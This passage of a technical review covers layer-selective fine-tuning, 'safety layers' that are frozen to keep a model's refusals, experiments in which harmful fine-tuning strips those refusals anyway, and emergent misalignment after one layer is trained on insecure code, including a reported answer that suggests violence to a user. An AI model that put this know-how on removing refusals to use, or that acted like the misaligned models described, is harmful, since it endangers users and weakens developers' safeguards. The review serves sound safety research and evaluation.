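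After training on mathematics, all versions of a given model had similar mathematics scores. Mistral-7B's score, for example, rose from 38.1% to 55.4% with LoRA on all layers and to 56.2% with the selected layers. Scores differed much more in common-sense reasoning, which the training did not target. The table gives average accuracy on three common-sense tests, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | All layers | Random layers | Selected layers |
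|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

The random version trained as many layers as the selected one. In Llama-3.2-3B, the random version avoided most of the loss, so the benefit there came mainly from training fewer layers. In the other three models, the choice of layers mattered more than their number. But training only the selected layers did not prevent forgetting in Mistral-7B, which still lost 18 percentage points, and lost 20 when Pang and colleagues trained those layers on code instead.

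The scores for Llama-3-8B raise doubts about what these tests measure. Random guessing would give about 28%, and the untrained model apparently did little better, at 32.0%. After training on code, it scored 61.7% with LoRA on all layers and 67.4% with the selected layers. The training probably raised the scores by getting the model to answer in the expected format more often, since code examples are unlikely to have taught it that much common sense. Training all layers on mathematics may have had the opposite effect, because the model then scored 18.5% on a test with three options, where guessing would give about 33%. Some of the forgetting in the table may therefore be a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. Users would notice either problem, but a developer could probably fix the way the model answers more easily than restore lost knowledge.

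A developer can also train every layer and penalise changes to the weights. Pang and colleagues tried one penalty on any change from the original weights and a second that scales with each weight's Fisher score. In Llama-3.2-3B, common-sense accuracy was 52.5% with the first penalty and 50.9% with the second, compared with 58.1% for layer selection. Both penalties also gave slightly lower mathematics scores than layer selection.

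Other comparisons give less reason to expect that training fewer layers protects a model from forgetting. *Aletheia*, which selects layers by gradient size, reports that its main models lost at most 0.5 percentage points more on MMLU than models with LoRA on all layers. This is a good result for a method meant to save time, but not an improvement in retention. Both methods favour layers that are sensitive to the new task, so the different outcomes are probably due more to the tests, the training data or the strength of the training.

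How strongly a model is trained may also explain why studies disagree about which fine-tuning methods cause the least forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five related methods in 12 settings and finds that LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine. In one of the exceptions, a small adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA caused the most forgetting, and the selected run had an unusually high learning rate. The paper also reports that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the largest components of the original weights, often causes more forgetting than LoRA. Pang and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.2-3B, where common-sense accuracy was 59.0% after PiSSA on all layers and 43.8% after ordinary LoRA. A comparison of layers should therefore keep the method fixed and choose the learning rate separately for each set of layers.

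### How researchers located "safety layers"

Fine-tuning a chat model can weaken its trained refusals of malicious requests, even if the new data is harmless. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025) describes a small band of consecutive layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from ordinary ones, and proposes freezing them during fine-tuning to counter this weakening.

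The researchers searched for the band in two steps. They first compared the hidden states at the last position for pairs of questions, some with two ordinary questions and others with an ordinary and a malicious one. In the middle layers, a clear gap appeared between the cosine similarities of the two kinds of pairs. Comparing three of the models with their versions from before safety training suggested that the gap results from that training.

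The second step uses over-refusal to set the boundaries. A model may refuse the harmless question "How to kill the process?" because of the word "kill". The researchers scaled up the parameters of a candidate band of layers and counted how many such questions the model refused. If the count rose when they added a layer to the band, they took the layer to be related to safety. Adding a layer that had little to do with safety weakened the effect.

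Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the resulting bands:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32 | 11–15 |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 6–11 |

With these layers frozen, the fine-tuned models gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned ones and performed about as well on the new task. Fine-tuning this way also took less computing. Baek points out that the evidence comes from only four models and a private set of about 700 questions, and doesn't include tests against strong and varied adversarial prompts.

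The paper also divides the layers into three stages of its own, and it places the detection of malicious intent before the full analysis of meaning. Although judging intent would seem to require understanding the request, telling the two groups of questions apart may not take much understanding. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 on their own harmful and harmless prompts. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

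Lee and colleagues also found that the distinction exists before safety training. Linear probes on three base models reached 0.91–0.94, nearly as high as on the safety-trained versions (0.95–0.98). This is compatible with a gap in cosine similarity that appears only after safety training, because a probe can detect a small but consistent difference, while cosine similarity drops noticeably only if the difference makes up a large part of the hidden state. Safety training may therefore enlarge an existing difference and connect it to refusal, rather than teach the model to recognise harmful requests from scratch.

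### Whether other data point to the same region

If safeguards depend on a particular region of the model, a method for locating that region should find the same one whichever set of harmful questions it uses. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* for the safety-layers method and three others, which select individual weights, neurons or parts of a LoRA adapter.

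For safety layers, the gap in similarity appeared consistently across ten sets of questions. But Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second step with a new judge they built on GPT-4, and found no unique band across three sets. The rough region therefore has better support than its exact first and last layers. This doesn't refute the published boundaries, because the new judge may have counted refusals differently from the original scoring.

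They scored the other methods by intersection over union, which is the number of parameters selected with every set of questions divided by the number selected with at least one set. With ten sets, the overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but it was 0.01 for the LoRA method on Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to the questions used.

Their measure is strict, though, because it counts a parameter as shared only if all ten sets selected it. Suppose each set recovers a random 95% of one true region and fills the remaining 5% with unrelated parameters. The intersection then contains about 60% of the region (0.95¹⁰), while the union is about 1.5 times the region's size. The overlap is only about 0.40, even though each set is 95% correct.

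A second result is harder to explain this way. When Li and colleagues removed every parameter that also mattered for ordinary questions, the overlap fell much further, from 0.48–0.62 to 0.14–0.19 for neurons. The sets therefore mostly shared parameters that the model also uses for harmless requests, which makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. Freezing such parameters may restrict what the model can learn, and changing them for another purpose may weaken refusals.

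### Whether freezing the band protects refusals

Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagreed about whether freezing a safety region protects a model during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested the published bands in the same four models, using deliberately harmful training data. The models refused over 92% of harmful requests before training and at most 19% after. In every model, they could not distinguish the effect of freezing the band from that of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.

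They attribute the difference from the original results to the training data, saying the earlier tests used only ordinary instructions or data with a hidden trigger. However, Baek's slides also list harmful data among the original tests, so the data may not explain all of the difference.

Lee and colleagues also located a region themselves in six other models, by copying hidden states from each original model into its damaged version and finding the depth at which refusals returned. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the training from the start, but the models still lost nearly all their refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which copied states restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, above the frozen layers. As with edited facts, the place where a behaviour could be restored was not the only place where training could change it.

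Llama-Guard still rated fewer answers unsafe after training with this region frozen than after unrestricted training. Freezing the same number of other layers achieved almost none of this improvement. The share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

The method worked best when harmful examples got into the training data by accident. When 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's training examples were harmful, the model with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, compared with 92–96% before training, and it learned its intended task. In tests on four models with only a few harmful examples, freezing the measured region preserved more refusals than freezing the same number of other layers. The choice of layers can therefore help a developer whose data contains a few mistakes, but it doesn't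 dependably protect against someone who chooses the training data.

### Broad misconduct from one trained layer

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code became hostile or extremist in conversations about other subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, a June 2025 post, shows that training a single layer can be enough. The experimenters applied LoRA, at ranks 4 and 32, to one layer at a time of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and trained it on the same insecure code. Even a rank-32 adapter covering every matrix in the layer would contain only about 4.2 million parameters, roughly 0.01% of the model's total.

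The experimenters then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and they checked by hand that some low-scoring answers were truly misaligned. In one of these answers, the model suggested violence to a user who was tired of their husband.

| Trained layer | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| 21 | strong |
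| 31 | moderate |
| 41 | strong |
| 51 | almost none |

The effect was generally stronger at rank 32 than at rank 4. All the adapters made the model less coherent, especially the one at layer 21, which sometimes made the model write code that nobody had asked for. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect general damage rather than misalignment. Training the same layers on secure code would help to separate the two.

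The post's results at layer 51 don't establish that late layers are safe to train. The post covers only four layers, and the pattern was irregular, with a weaker effect at layer 31 than at layers 21 and 41. Late layers also failed to protect refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where the damage shifted to later layers.

To find out what the adapters had learned, the experimenters measured how each one shifted the hidden states at its layer on an unrelated task. They averaged the shifts and added the result to the original model as a steering vector. This reproduced some of the misalignment, but only when they multiplied the vector by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. At a similar level of misalignment, the steered models were less coherent than the trained ones. An adapter therefore seems to do more than add a fixed vector, perhaps because its effect depends on the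 prompt.

### Why a change to one layer spreads

A change to one layer alters the input of every later layer, and two linear layers are enough to show the consequences. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first measures how much a question is about code, and the second how much it calls for a warning. Layer 1 multiplies the state by a matrix A, and layer 2 multiplies the result by a matrix B:

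output = B · A · h

A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so layer 1 passes the state on unchanged. B has the rows (1, 0) and (−3, 2). Its first row gives a score for writing code, and its second row gives a score for adding a warning. The model adds the warning if the second score is positive.

A developer wants more code and trains only layer 1, which changes the first row of A from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Two questions then give these results:

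| Question | h | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | (1, 0) | code 1, warning −3 | code 2, warning −6 |
| Write a script that deletes files | (0.5, 1) | code 0.5, warning 0.5 | code 1, warning −1 |

On the first question, the training did what the developer wanted. On the second, the model no longer adds a warning, although layer 2 is unchanged and no question in the training called for a warning. When layer 2 learned to subtract three times the first entry, that entry was still small.

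If ΔA is the change to layer 1, the change in the output is:

B · ΔA · h

A prompt is unaffected only if the change doesn't respond to its hidden state (ΔA · h = 0) or if the later layer ignores the result. With rank-1 LoRA, ΔA is the product of a column vector u and a row vector v, so the change in the output becomes:

(v · h) × (B · u)

The first factor is a single number that depends on the prompt, and the second is the same for every prompt. In the example, u and v are both (1, 0), and B · u is (1, −3). For every prompt with some connection to code, the layer's output therefore moves towards writing code and away from warnings, by an amount that varies with the prompt. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can change, but not the number of prompts affected.

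Real layers also have attention and non-linear functions, so later layers may amplify a change or partly cancel it. The residual stream carries the change directly to the end of the stack, and the change also alters the updates that the layers in between make. How far it spreads therefore depends on the whole model and can't be determined from the trained layer alone.

### When training fewer parameters has broader effects

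*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code showed more emergent misalignment after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning can change every weight. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning, with 3,200 answers in each case. The base model showed the same pattern (1.84% after LoRA and 0.06% after full fine-tuning), so safety or instruction training can't be the cause. A single run on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also had a higher rate of misaligned answers after LoRA (16 of 400) than after full fine-tuning (1 of 160).

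The paper suggests that full fine-tuning can change the model enough to learn a separate way of writing insecure code. LoRA can change less, so it may instead strengthen a misaligned persona that is already in the model and writes such code. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a similar explanation and warns that methods like LoRA may carry risks that ordinary training does not.

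This remains a hypothesis. Full fine-tuning does cause emergent misalignment in some other models and with other data, particularly collections of openly bad advice, so LoRA is not always the riskier method. The experiments also compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and do not test changing a few layers against changing all of them. But they show that changing fewer parameters does not always change behaviour less.

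The effect is also sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found misalignment both with a single adapter and with adapters throughout the model. The length of the training responses largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths but kept the content, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, so developers can't yet inspect hidden states instead of testing behaviour.

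### Checks for a targeted change

These results suggest several checks for anyone who trains, steers or edits chosen layers.

- Repeat the change with the same number of other layers. Without this control, Pang and colleagues could not have separated the benefit of their selection from that of training fewer layers, and the published safety bands would have looked more special than they were in Lee and colleagues' tests. Several random sets are better than one, and each needs a suitable learning rate and more than one random seed.
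- Let the model write its answers, because multiple-choice scores can hide damage. Free text also reveals whether a low score reflects lost knowledge or an unexpected answer format.
- Ask enough open questions to detect rare behaviour. If a model gives misaligned answers 3.41% of the time, a sample of 100 answers will almost certainly include at least one. At a rate of 0.34%, a sample of that size will contain none 71% of the time, and it takes about 880 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one.
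- Test languages and tasks that the training did not touch, and report them separately. An average can hide a collapse in one language. The tests should include tasks close to the target, because their hidden states are more likely to overlap with the change.
- Vary the amount of training data and the length of training. Lee and colleagues' freezing method preserved refusals with a few harmful examples but not with many, so a test at one setting would have been misleading in either direction.
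- Measure refusals before and after with the same prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. One attempt by Lee and colleagues to repair a damaged model brought refusals of harmful requests up to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless ones.
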